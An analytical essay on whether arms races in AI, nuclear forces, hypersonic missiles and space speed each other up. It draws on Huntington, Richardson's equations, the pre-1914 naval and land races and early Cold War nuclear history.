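# Arms races in several technologies at once, and whether leaders can keep pace with AI

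## What an arms race is, and who the leaders are

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up or improve their weapons largely in response to each other. Britain and Germany competed this way in battleships before the First World War, as did the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Great powers now compete at the same time in artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear forces, hypersonic missiles (which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound), space, drones and cyber operations. Commentators tend to describe each as a separate arms race.

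Writing about this competition often rests on three claims: that races in several technologies speed each other up, that whoever is ahead must move faster to stay ahead, and that political leaders can no longer decide as fast as AI develops. Each could be true even if the other two are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The word "leader" has two meanings here. It can refer to a front-runner, the state or company that is ahead in a given field, or to political leaders, the heads of government, ministers, legislators and senior commanders who must make decisions about the technology. The interests of the two groups can conflict even within one country. A government that tells its companies to develop a technology faster to stay ahead leaves its own ministers less time to decide.

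### Reaction to a rival

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as competitive arming in peacetime by two states or coalitions whose aims conflict or who fear each other. He thought a race begins only when both sides set their targets relative to each other. A state that wants forty ships to guard its forty ports will stop at forty, but one that wants 50% more ships than its rival must build more whenever the rival does. Huntington therefore excluded the US naval buildup of the 1880s and 1890s, because the United States apparently enlarged its fleet without regard to what any other power was building.

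Outsiders cannot easily see why a government arms, so in 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a measure based on the growth of military spending. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, both sides' budgets grow by more than 10 percent a year at the same time, sometimes by 20 or 25 percent, because of their rivalry rather than domestic causes. A state that replaces old aircraft at the usual pace is modernising its forces, even if it has a particular enemy in mind.

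A technology race is a contest to develop a powerful technology first. The examples in EA Forum's *Technology race* include weapons of mass destruction, spaceflight and advanced AI. Such a race can overlap with an arms race, as the race for the atomic bomb did, but it need not involve a weapon. Commercial competition differs from both, because two companies can compete for the same customers without making either government feel less safe.

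That feeling of being less safe keeps many arms races going. In 1978 Robert Jervis, another political scientist, described the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. In 1889, for example, France reorganised its army and made a far larger share of its young men liable to serve. Germany added 20,000 men the next year and a larger number three years later, justifying the later increase by pointing to French and Russian expansion. This could continue without either side wanting a war. By 1914, according to Huntington, German officers believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while French officers believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

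Arming against a rival can be reasonable. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that a less secure rival may also be more cautious. Arming does harm when the rival arms in response, leaving both states with the same balance of power as before and less money for everything else.

### Quantity and quality

A state can build more of the weapons it already has or replace them with better ones. Huntington thought races in quality were less likely to end in war than races in quantity, mainly because each innovation partly restarts the contest. In a race in quantity, the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and stays there, and the other side must then give up or fight while it still has a chance. A new type of weapon removes part of that lead because at first neither side has many.

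He took his clearest example from the British and French navies. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line, the heaviest warships of the day, and France had 45. The French then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line. Britain still had many more sailing ships, but they had lost much of their military value. By 1861 Britain led in steam as well, by 53 to 35, but the French had moved on to ironclads, in which they led or drew level until 1865. Britain recovered each time because the new kinds of ship removed only part of its advantage and left its superior industry intact.

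Huntington's second reason is the burden on society. A race in quantity takes more men and money out of civilian life every year, and governments stir up hostility to make the sacrifice acceptable. In a race in quality, they mostly shift money from old weapons to new ones. While ironclads were replacing wooden ships, British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867. The saving disappears if a state keeps both the old force and the new one.

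This theory has problems. Huntington also held that war is most likely in the opening phase of a race, when neither side knows how the other will respond. If innovation keeps restarting the race, something like that opening phase keeps recurring, so the two ideas are hard to reconcile. The argument also depends on rivals reaching each new weapon at nearly the same time. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb only ten months after the United States, but it had taken four years to match the American atomic bomb. A longer monopoly would give the country ahead a real opportunity to exploit its lead. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors added that very short warning times could cause a nuclear war that neither side wanted, however equal the two forces were.

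### When races overlap

Arms races overlap when they involve the same rivals in the same years and something links the fields. The link can be a shared budget, a component that both kinds of weapon need, or a fear that carries over from one field to the other. Argentina and Chile were still building up their navies against each other in 1902, four years after Germany began its naval challenge to Britain, but those two races don't count as overlapping because they had different rivals and no evident influence on each other. The European powers before 1914 come much closer to this definition. Military Strategy Magazine recounts how they were arming on land, at sea and, for the first time, in the air.

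This definition leaves open whether the link speeds the races up or slows them down. Huntington expected it to slow them. He thought that cost generally prevents a state from running separate races against two powers in two kinds of force. Germany, his example, hardly enlarged its army in the first decade of the twentieth century, while it was paying for a navy. He argued that even two states with complete armed forces normally concentrate on the one type of weapon with which they can hurt each other most. If that is still true, six simultaneous arms races between the same rivals would be very unusual. Either states can now afford far more than they could in 1958, when he wrote, or some of the six are not arms races.

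### The hard case of AI

AI is the most doubtful case of the six because it is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed armies along with everything else. People can also easily misjudge a rival's progress in AI, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They noted that American experts had twice raced against an opponent who was not really racing, first during the Second World War and again in the late 1950s over a supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

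The wartime case is the more instructive of the two because the mistake was reasonable. Scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. The United States still spent 0.4 percent of its national output on the bomb in 1944 alone. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. But they object that poor intelligence led to the bomb being built sooner, and that the Soviet Union could then steal the results.

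Belfield and Ruhl expect AI to produce more errors of this kind because software is much harder to inspect than missile silos, which satellites can count. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could fake an advance and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to match it. They conclude that governments should gather better intelligence before they sprint, but they do not rule out sprinting. Their warning shows that sincere fear on one side is weak evidence that the other side is racing, though it does not show that the present competition in AI is imaginary.

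Scharre's objection is based on spending. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In October 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 percent. He also called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", meaning that learning how to use the technology matters more than having it first or even having the best version. Armies that worked out what tanks were for, for example, gained more than those that merely owned them. He does see a danger of an arms race in speed, in which each side automates its decisions for fear that the other will decide faster.

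One reply to Scharre is that the defence budget leaves out most investment in AI, which comes from private companies. He acknowledges this but says that little of that investment goes into weapons. His answer is weaker now that armed forces buy from the same industry. For example, the American software company Palantir supplies language models to militaries, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

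American and Chinese AI companies clearly react to each other. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model four months after OpenAI's o1 showed that models could improve by reasoning at length before they answer. Meta then reportedly set up teams to analyze DeepSeek's methods. This is good evidence of a technology race, but on its own it isn't evidence of an arms race, because phone companies compete in much the same way.

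The stronger evidence comes from governments. The White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal, a relative target of the kind Huntington had in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than AI whose goals don't perfectly match human ones. The Senate committee that writes the defence budget justifies its spending in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* by citing the threat from increasingly aligned adversaries, and lists China first.

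Politicians and companies have domestic reasons to make such statements, and Wallace's definition excludes arming that comes from domestic pressure. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, which both stood to gain, invoked China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates the security dilemma it is meant to describe, because each side takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. An arms race also requires two sides, and these statements are all American. Only Chinese decisions could show that Beijing is arming in response.

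AI's share of the newest budget request may be higher than Scharre's 1 percent, depending on what is counted. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion. The news site MeriTalk reports that $58.5 billion of this, or about 4 percent, is for AI and joint command and control. But $46 billion of that is for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", meaning computing infrastructure that the government would own. The remaining $12.5 billion is about 1.1 percent of the $1.1 trillion that the Pentagon wants in ordinary annual funding, which is close to Scharre's figure. Adding the $53.6 billion requested for drones to the full $58.5 billion would raise the share of the total request to nearly 8 percent, although much of the drone money would pay for aircraft and factories.

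The 4 percent depends on Congress, because the $46 billion is part of a separate $350 billion package. As of mid-October 2026, lawmakers had passed neither that package nor the regular defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). Whether the United States meets Wallace's growth test also depends on the package. The full request is far above his threshold, at 44 percent more than the previous year according to MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones*. Without the package, the increase is about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation, just below the threshold.

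For now, the competition in AI fits the definition of a technology race better than that of an arms race. Its military part is small, but the Pentagon wants to expand it very quickly while also buying more ships, aircraft and missiles. Huntington expected a race in quality to become expensive only in this situation.

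## How one arms race can speed up another

Huntington expected separate arms races to slow each other down, since a state that pays for a navy has less left for its army. This view and the opposite one, that races speed each other up, can both be partly right, because a contest in one domain (a single field of competition, such as space or nuclear forces) can affect another in several ways at once. Each such effect is a coupling, which is upward if it speeds up the other contest and downward if it slows it down.

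### Links that speed races up

States sometimes respond to a weapon by developing a different technology. A state that fears its rival's missile defences can put several warheads on each missile, as the superpowers did during the Cold War, or it can build a weapon that interceptors struggle to hit. A hypersonic glide vehicle, for example, rides a rocket into the upper atmosphere and then glides to its target, changing course on the way. Manning (2020) writes in *National security impact* that such weapons could evade missile defences.

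The political scientist James Fearon thinks that American missile defences, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, also contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Such weapons then gave Washington a reason to improve its defences. In 2019 the US government announced that these must deal with advanced Russian and Chinese delivery systems as well as North Korean and Iranian missiles, according to Chyba (2020), *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*.

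AI can speed up other arms races by making the equipment in them more useful. Chyba calls AI an enabling technology, meaning one with uses across many areas of military practice. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, describes how AI can combine data from space sensors, drones and hacked phones to track targets that survive by moving, such as aircraft carriers and many missiles. An armed force that can interpret more images has a reason to buy more satellites and drones. Its rival then has a reason to hide better or to attack the satellites. AI could also help design weapons, but Fearon points out that carrying out even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions. AI should therefore affect other races fastest where the improvement is mostly in software, as in targeting.

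A state that is losing in one domain can also bet on another, hoping to leapfrog its rival. The British navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for its battleships, while the upstart navies of Japan and the United States saw how carriers could change sea power. A century later, American intelligence reported that Russia and China would soon have working anti-satellite weapons, which either could use in a war to offset the American advantage in space. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports one explanation for such choices. In some technologies, returns rise with scale, so the dominant side becomes more dominant and the weaker side does better to compete with something else. The bet starts a new race, but it may also take effort away from the old one.

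Secrecy can also spread an arms race from one technology to another. A missile defence system needs tests that rivals can watch, but they may not learn of a government's progress in AI or cyber weapons until it uses them, and perhaps not even then. Chyba argues that a state that cannot see its rival's progress is more likely to plan for the worst. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that two states may disagree about who is ahead because AI is so hard to measure. A government that cannot rule out a hidden weakness in its computer networks may try to protect itself by building more of something it can measure, such as warheads.

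Secrecy could also be a mild force for peace. Fearon suggests that commanders who suspect hackers inside their own systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, which could make them slower to start a war. But this suspicion gives them no reason to buy fewer weapons.

### Links that slow races down

One arms race can slow another, most clearly by competing with it for money. In the 1980s President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. By early 1989 its cost threatened several other military investment plans, according to the Italian institute IAI (1989), and the new Bush administration decided to cut SDI's funding for 1990 to 1994 by $7 billion. Programs compete this way only while the total budget is hard to raise. If Congress grants the Pentagon's full request for 2027, spending on ships, missiles,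 drones and AI can all grow for a while.

Other shortages take longer to solve with money. A software engineer who works on missile guidance cannot spend the same hours on a cyber weapon, and new engineers need years of training. Advanced chips are another possible bottleneck. A large share of them comes from Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues note, so a disruption there could force AI companies and weapons makers to compete for the rest. But this dependence also encourages arms buildups, because it gives the United States and China one more reason to prepare for a conflict over the island. An electricity shortage would slow AI but probably have little effect on the other contests, because data centres need power in bulk and missile forces do not.

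Political attention is also scarce, so a missile race could slow an AI race or speed it up. A government preoccupied with missiles may start fewer AI programmes, or it may fail to negotiate limits on AI. Chyba warns that some technologies may advance faster than states can agree on rules for them.

Strength in one domain can also make a race in another unnecessary. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. If he is right, a nuclear power has little need to match a rival's progress in AI to avoid conquest, as long as its nuclear weapons can survive an attack.

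### Richardson's equations

Whether the upward or the downward links win depends on how strong they are, and a simple model shows what "strong" would have to mean. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was there. For two identical states with arms x and y, his model of an arms race is:

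dx/dt = ay − cx + g

dy/dt = ax − cy + g

The left side is the speed at which a state's stock of arms grows. The number a measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms. The number c measures fatigue, the burden of the arms it already has, and g is a constant grievance that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival.

If a = 0.8, c = 1 and g = 1, and each state has a stock of x, each stock grows at a rate of 1 − 0.2x, which is zero when x is 5. Below that level both states build up, and above it they cut back. If a were at least as large as c, there would be no such level and both would keep arming without limit. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) restates the general condition for two states that differ: the race settles if the product of their fatigue coefficients is greater than the product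 of their reaction coefficients.

There is little evidence for the equations. Richardson saw support for them in the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Smith objects that spending can grow this way for purely domestic reasons, or because both sides are responding to a third country. He reports that most surveys of later studies find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. The timing suggests that competition in a new domain can change an existing arms race, though this is only one case.

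Richardson said that he was describing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Brito and Intriligator's *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974) instead treats arming as a decision about how to divide resources when nobody knows how effective the weapons will be.

### Two states and two domains

To include coupling, let each state have one stock of arms in domain 1 and another in domain 2. The equation for a state's stock in domain 1 becomes:

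dx₁/dt = ay₁ + by₂ − cx₁ − dx₂ + g

The other three stocks follow the same rule. The new number b is the upward coupling, which measures how much a rival's stock in one domain adds to a state's arming in the other. The downward coupling, d, measures how much a state's own stock in one domain slows its arming in the other by using up money and engineers. If the two states and the two domains are alike and all the stocks start equal, they stay equal, and each grows at a rate of (a + b − c − d)x + g. The sum in brackets is the common growth rate, and the stocks settle only if it is negative. The following cases keep a = 0.8, c = 1 and g = 1.

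| Case | b | d | Common growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain alone | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | Settles at 5 |
| Reaction across domains | 0.3 | 0 | +0.1 | Both domains grow without limit |
| Reaction and a shared budget | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Both domains settle at 10 |
| Reaction and a very tight budget | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | One domain takes over |

These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real race, but they show that two races can each be stable alone and still grow without limit together. Smith mentions a similar result for countries, where three rivals can be unstable as a group even though every pair would be stable. A shared budget can stop the growth, but the stocks then settle at 10 in each domain instead of 5, so races can push each other much higher even when they don't grow forever.

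With a very tight budget, both domains could in principle settle at 2, but this balance is unstable. If both states begin with slightly more in domain 1, the gap between the domains widens until domain 2 is empty and domain 1 settles at 5, as it would alone. This matches Huntington's claim that rivals normally concentrate on one type of weapon. In the model, this happens only when the competition for resources is much stronger than the reaction across domains.

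A runaway also requires each domain to provoke arming in the other. Suppose there is no shared budget, and arms in domain 1 provoke arming in domain 2, with b = 0.3 as before, but not the reverse. Domain 1 then stays at 5, while domain 2 increases greatly but settles at 12.5. Anyone who claims that AI and nuclear weapons drive each other upwards therefore needs to show how a nuclear buildup speeds up AI, as well as how AI speeds up a nuclear buildup.

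Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to Richardson's model, since governments need time to gather intelligence, debate and build factories. They find that a stable race becomes unstable once the delay passes a threshold, which is only a third as long as an earlier study had claimed. With the numbers above, their formula gives a threshold of 0.87 of the model's time unit for one domain and 0.68 for the coupled case that settles at 10, so a shorter delay would destabilize coupled races. Beyond the threshold, the two states take turns being ahead, by larger and larger margins. But this model assumes governments react late to their own arms as well as to their rival's. If only their knowledge of the rival were late, the one-domain race would settle however long the delay, because fatigue would still act at once and outweigh the delayed reaction.

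The dispute over SDI led researchers to publish arms race models with several types of weapon. Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI on the Arms Race*, gave each superpower intercontinental missiles, missile defences, and weapons for attacking those defences, such as anti-satellite weapons. They simulated the race under many assumptions and varied the speed of the buildup at random to represent unpredictable human decisions. *Strategic and political implications of strategic defense systems development* uses similar models to argue for missile defence, partly on the grounds that a race in offensive weapons alone is unstable. That argument works only if the rival does not answer the defences with still more missiles, meaning that b is small, and Poseidon gives reason to doubt this.

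### Chyba's questions

No one can measure these numbers for weapons that hardly exist yet. Chyba, who teaches astrophysics and international affairs at Princeton, instead offers a list of questions for assessing whether a new technology would make nuclear war more likely in a crisis or encourage a cycle of action and reaction between rivals.

Some of his questions are about pace: whether the technology is a weapon or an enabling technology, how quickly it will spread, whether rivals can see each other's progress, and whether diplomacy can keep up. Others are about deterrence and defence, such as whether a victim could identify its attacker, whether spying could look like preparation for a first strike, and whether the available defences would calm a rival or alarm it. He also asks whether leaders would lose time or information during a crisis, and whether the system could fail too quickly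 for people to step in.

Leaders can keep up with the development of hypersonic gliders fairly well. States have to test them, so each major power should have a fair idea of how far the others have got, and a treaty to limit them is technically possible. Gliders are more worrying in a crisis, perhaps mainly because they can manoeuvre, which hides their targets until the last few minutes. China might then mistake an attack on its conventional forces for one on its nuclear forces. Their speed may matter less, since ordinary ballistic warheads reach Mach 24 and, as the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin has pointed out, a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away already arrives in fourteen minutes.

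Gliders may also link nuclear weapons back to AI, because a race in missiles could create demand for military AI. Two US Air Force strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that fast or stealthy Russian weapons could leave American leaders too little time to respond. They suggested that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack and directs American nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. This is a proposal, not American policy, and Chyba objects that such a system would be prone to serious error because its parts would interact in complicated ways and faster than people could intervene.

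The United States could respond to anti-satellite weapons by preparing to launch replacements for lost early-warning satellites, but these would take hours to arrive, and a nuclear missile takes about thirty minutes. The replacements would do little to reassure leaders who had just lost their warning system. Chyba therefore prefers measures that make the system harder to disable, such as spreading its sensors over many satellites.

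### Could AI expose hidden nuclear weapons?

The strongest current example of one arms race speeding up another is the fear that AI will make nuclear forces easier to find. A nuclear power deters attack because some of its weapons would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Underground silos no longer guarantee survival. Chyba writes that no reinforcement will save a missile if a warhead of several hundred kilotons lands within 100 metres of its silo. Russia and China therefore put some missiles on trucks, and the United States relies heavily on submarines, but these forces are safe only while an enemy cannot find them.

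To track the trucks, an enemy would need almost continuous images of vast road networks in all weathers, and AI to analyse them as they came in. Some of this technology was already appearing when Chyba wrote in 2020. Planet Labs had more than 300 small satellites that photographed all the land on Earth every day, and Capella Space was launching radar satellites intended to cover every point on Earth hourly. SpaceX was planning 12,000 communications satellites, which don't watch the ground but show that a constellation of that size is possible. None of these systems could follow a missile launcher from minute to minute, but Chyba thought one that could might be credible within twenty years. According to Manning, swarms of underwater drones could locate or disable missile submarines.

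Bracken is more confident. He writes that AI, combined with other technologies, already offers a new capability to track and destroy moving targets, and that the effects on nuclear forces are unavoidable. He illustrates this with the phone apps that American car insurers give drivers a discount for using. The apps record speed, routes and even left turns, and can distinguish a parent's driving from a teenager's. But drivers install them willingly and have no particular reason to hide. The comparison shows how much AI can learn from good data, but not whether an enemy could get such data about a missile crew that is trying to deceive it.

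Fearon replies that the search would fail against any state that had prepared for it. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, truck, bomber and buried cache at nearly the same time, and could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. If a state has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 percent. The attacker also would not know that the figure was 99 percent, because no realistic test could establish it. Fearon doubts that any AI, however advanced, could estimate it reliably.

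The defender can make the search harder still by adding decoys and moving its launchers at random, and it can disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them. These countries could also hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into enemy cities. Fearon cites the strategist Edward Geist, who thinks that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer.

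This reply assumes that the defender's forces are "well-postured", meaning arranged so that enough would survive, which a poor or careless state may not manage. It also assumes that the defender has time to respond. Fearon accepts that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation, and software can improve faster than a navy can build submarines. Having many launchers also gives less protection if their chances of survival are not independent, since a single breakthrough could reveal all 100 at once.

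Fearon also excludes AI scenarios such as mass mind control, because if anything is possible, no policy can help. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Their objection is strongest for an AI far more intelligent than people, but Fearon's argument is more convincing for the systems that governments could use in the next few years.

Even if he is right that AI will not end nuclear deterrence, AI could still speed up the nuclear arms race. He accepts that it might lead to "more nuclear arms racing". His countermeasures are a form of arming, and a state may adopt them long before the danger is real. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a technology, whatever it can actually do. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that even an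 unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis.

How much the race speeds up depends on which countermeasures states choose. Decoys make a first strike harder without threatening anyone, although Chyba notes that they would complicate arms control. Additional warheads and launchers give the rival a new threat to respond to, and having more launchers to track gives it a reason to improve its AI and buy more satellites. This would complete the feedback loop that a runaway arms race requires. A state could also adopt a policy of launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. This requires few new weapons, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

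## Overlapping arms races before 1914 and in the Cold War

The European powers before 1914 and the superpowers during the Cold War competed in several kinds of weapon at once. Their history lets us check whether these races sped each other up, whether the front-runner kept its lead by moving faster, and whether political leaders kept up.

### HMS Dreadnought and the naval race

In 1900 Britain had the largest navy in the world, and its policy was to keep that navy at least as large as the next two combined. This policy made sense because 58 percent of the calories its people ate came from overseas. Germany's challenge began in 1898, when Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded parliament to pay for eleven battleships. Tirpitz wanted a fleet so strong that Britain could not destroy it without leaving itself exposed to France and Russia. He thought this would force Britain to make concessions,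 though he did not expect to defeat the Royal Navy. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) puts Germany's minimum aim at two large warships for every three British ones.

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, only 14 months after approving it. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Jane's Fighting Ships, the standard yearbook, rated it equal to two or three ordinary battleships. Every navy's older battleships therefore lost value, and Britain had the most of them, just as it had the most sailing warships when steam replaced sail.

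Ross (2004) argues in *Dreadnought* that Britain was willing to give up its lead in older battleships because it expected to build new ones faster than Germany. The older British fleet would probably have lost much of its value anyway, because the United States and Japan were also planning battleships with mainly big guns.

Moving first gave Britain a lead of almost three years, since Germany's first comparable ship entered service only in late 1909. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which connects the Baltic to the North Sea, and did not finish until June 1914. Despite the new ships, Britain's naval budget initially fell, from about £37 million in 1904–05 to about £31 million in 1907–08, partly because the navy scrapped old ships.

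Britain's lead then shrank sharply. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four, while Britain's Liberal government, which wanted money for social programmes, ordered only two. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Britain then had twelve of the new capital ships (dreadnoughts and the faster battlecruisers) built or under construction, and Germany had ten. Germany's total was 83 percent of Britain's, well above Tirpitz's target. After a public outcry, Parliament authorised eight more for 1909–10, four of which it would cancel if Germany agreed to negotiate an end to the race.

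Germany did not agree, and Britain outbuilt it. By a common count, Britain had 29 of these ships in service when war broke out and Germany had 17, or 59 percent as many. The British naval budget had meanwhile risen to more than £51 million. As in the ironclad race of the 1860s, changing to a new type of ship was cheap as long as navies did not also compete in numbers. Britain kept its lead by moving faster, but the new design gained it only a few years. After that, its lead depended on its shipyards and its ability to raise taxes.

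Political leaders had enough time to respond, because a battleship took two years or more to build. Britain made its mistake in 1908 and corrected it in 1909. Germany's difficulty was that its navy made decisions on its own. Tirpitz learned of the British plans early in 1905 and had decided by the autumn to match them, without consulting the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow, who had to find the money, gradually concluded that Germany could not afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe. He resigned in July 1909, when he could not get new taxes through parliament.

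### Germany's return to the army

The naval race mostly took resources away from armies, both in Germany, which is Huntington's example, and in other countries. The historian David Stevenson (2016) writes in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* that Russia spent half of its re-equipment budget on its navy after losing a war to Japan in 1905. Austria-Hungary and Italy, supposedly allies, were building battleships against each other in the Adriatic. Earlier, France's naval race with Britain, in which ironclads replaced wooden ships, was part of the reason the French army was slow to modernise before Prussia defeated it in 1870.

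In the winter of 1911–12 the German government shifted its priority from battleships to the army. One reason was that the Russian army had reorganised in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster. Stevenson considers this the best candidate for the start of the land race, although Russia's planners wanted a more efficient army for use in any direction, not specifically against Germany. The other reason was the German government's disappointment in the 1911 crisis over Morocco, when its expensive fleet gave it little influence. Supporters of the army argued that more soldiers might do better.

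Germany passed an army law in 1912. That autumn Serbia, Montenegro and their allies went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and their gains threatened Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Germany responded with the much larger army law of 1913, which added well over 100,000 men. France then extended active military service from two years to three. Russia prepared its "Great Programme", a four-year plan to enlarge its army by nearly half a million men. Its parliament gave final approval on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination in Sarajevo. France and Russia had also agreed on new railways that would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18.

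This was mainly a race in trained men and speed of mobilisation. Stevenson estimates that continental armies spent less than a quarter of their budgets on equipment. Drawing on the historian David Herrmann, he writes that armies bought few machine guns and that aircraft and airships hardly affected total spending. Submarines had enthusiastic supporters in the British navy, but Britain still relied mainly on dreadnoughts for its defence in July 1914.

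The two races therefore competed for money more than they stimulated each other. But the naval race may have stimulated the land race indirectly. Skold argues that the German fleet helped to push Britain towards France and Russia, leaving Germany surrounded by hostile powers. If so, the fleet first held back the German army's growth and then, about ten years later, made the army seem too small. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because Russia's recovery and the wars in the Balkans would have alarmed German leaders even if Germany had never built a fleet.

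Historians also disagree about which race did more to cause the war. Stevenson stresses the land race, as does Herrmann in *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (1996). 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014) largely accepts their account but argues that the naval race also played a direct part. These views are compatible if German fear of Russia helps to explain why war began on the continent and British fear of the German fleet helps to explain why Britain joined it. The second point is uncertain, however. Skold discusses the argument that Britain would have had to fight anyway, since neutrality would have left it facing either a dominant Germany or a resentful France and Russia.

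### Why Germany's lead on land was dangerous

Germany led the arms race on land, and by expanding faster it made its future position worse. Its 1913 army law prompted France to expand its own army, and Russia, which had more men and money to draw on, was expanding too. Spending on battleships and then on soldiers had pushed the German government into deficit. It paid for the 1913 law with a one-off wealth tax, which passed only with Socialist votes. Another round of expansion would have been politically very difficult for Germany and Austria-Hungary, but less so for their rivals.

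In March 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the chancellor that the army was in a relatively strong position. Germany had already carried out most of the 1913 law. France had just called up two year-groups of conscripts at once to fill its larger army, so two thirds of its soldiers were new. It also lacked a good modern rifle and enough heavy artillery. Germany would lose these advantages within two or three years. Stevenson thinks an arms race is most dangerous at such a point, when one side is about to overtake the other. He doesn't claim that the race made war inevitable. In the spring of 1914, German leaders were still considering new railways and fortresses to preserve their advantage.

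An earlier race between the same powers ended peacefully. Between 1886 and 1894 Germany doubled its army budget, and in the ten years to 1893 Russia increased its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men to 610,000. Moltke's uncle, who then led the general staff, wanted to attack Russia in 1887 before it grew stronger, but Chancellor Otto von Bismarck refused. New French fortresses also made a quick victory in the west unlikely, which gave the generals less reason to insist.

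The race settled at a higher level of armaments, as stocks do in the stable cases of Richardson's model. The rivals then turned to other contests. Russia spent more on its forces in Asia, and both France and Russia were already building warships against Britain. By 1897 Germany felt secure enough on land to start building its own fleet. The end of one race had freed money and attention, which contributed to the next.

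These cases only partly support Huntington's view that arms races in quantity are more dangerous than races in quality. The race of 1910–14 was mostly about quantity and ended in war. But the race between France and Prussia from 1866 to 1870 also ended in war, and new rifles and steel cannon played a much larger part in it.

Political leaders could follow the land race as it happened, because each army law required months of preparation and a public debate. They had more trouble with the diplomatic crises, which came faster and involved larger military preparations each time. By early 1913 the European powers had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than in normal peacetime. The army laws of these years were largely responses to such crises, so governments made long-term decisions about their forces when they were most afraid.

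### From the atomic bomb to the satellite

Cold War weapons were linked more closely than battleships and armies had been, because one technology often made the next possible or necessary. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953.

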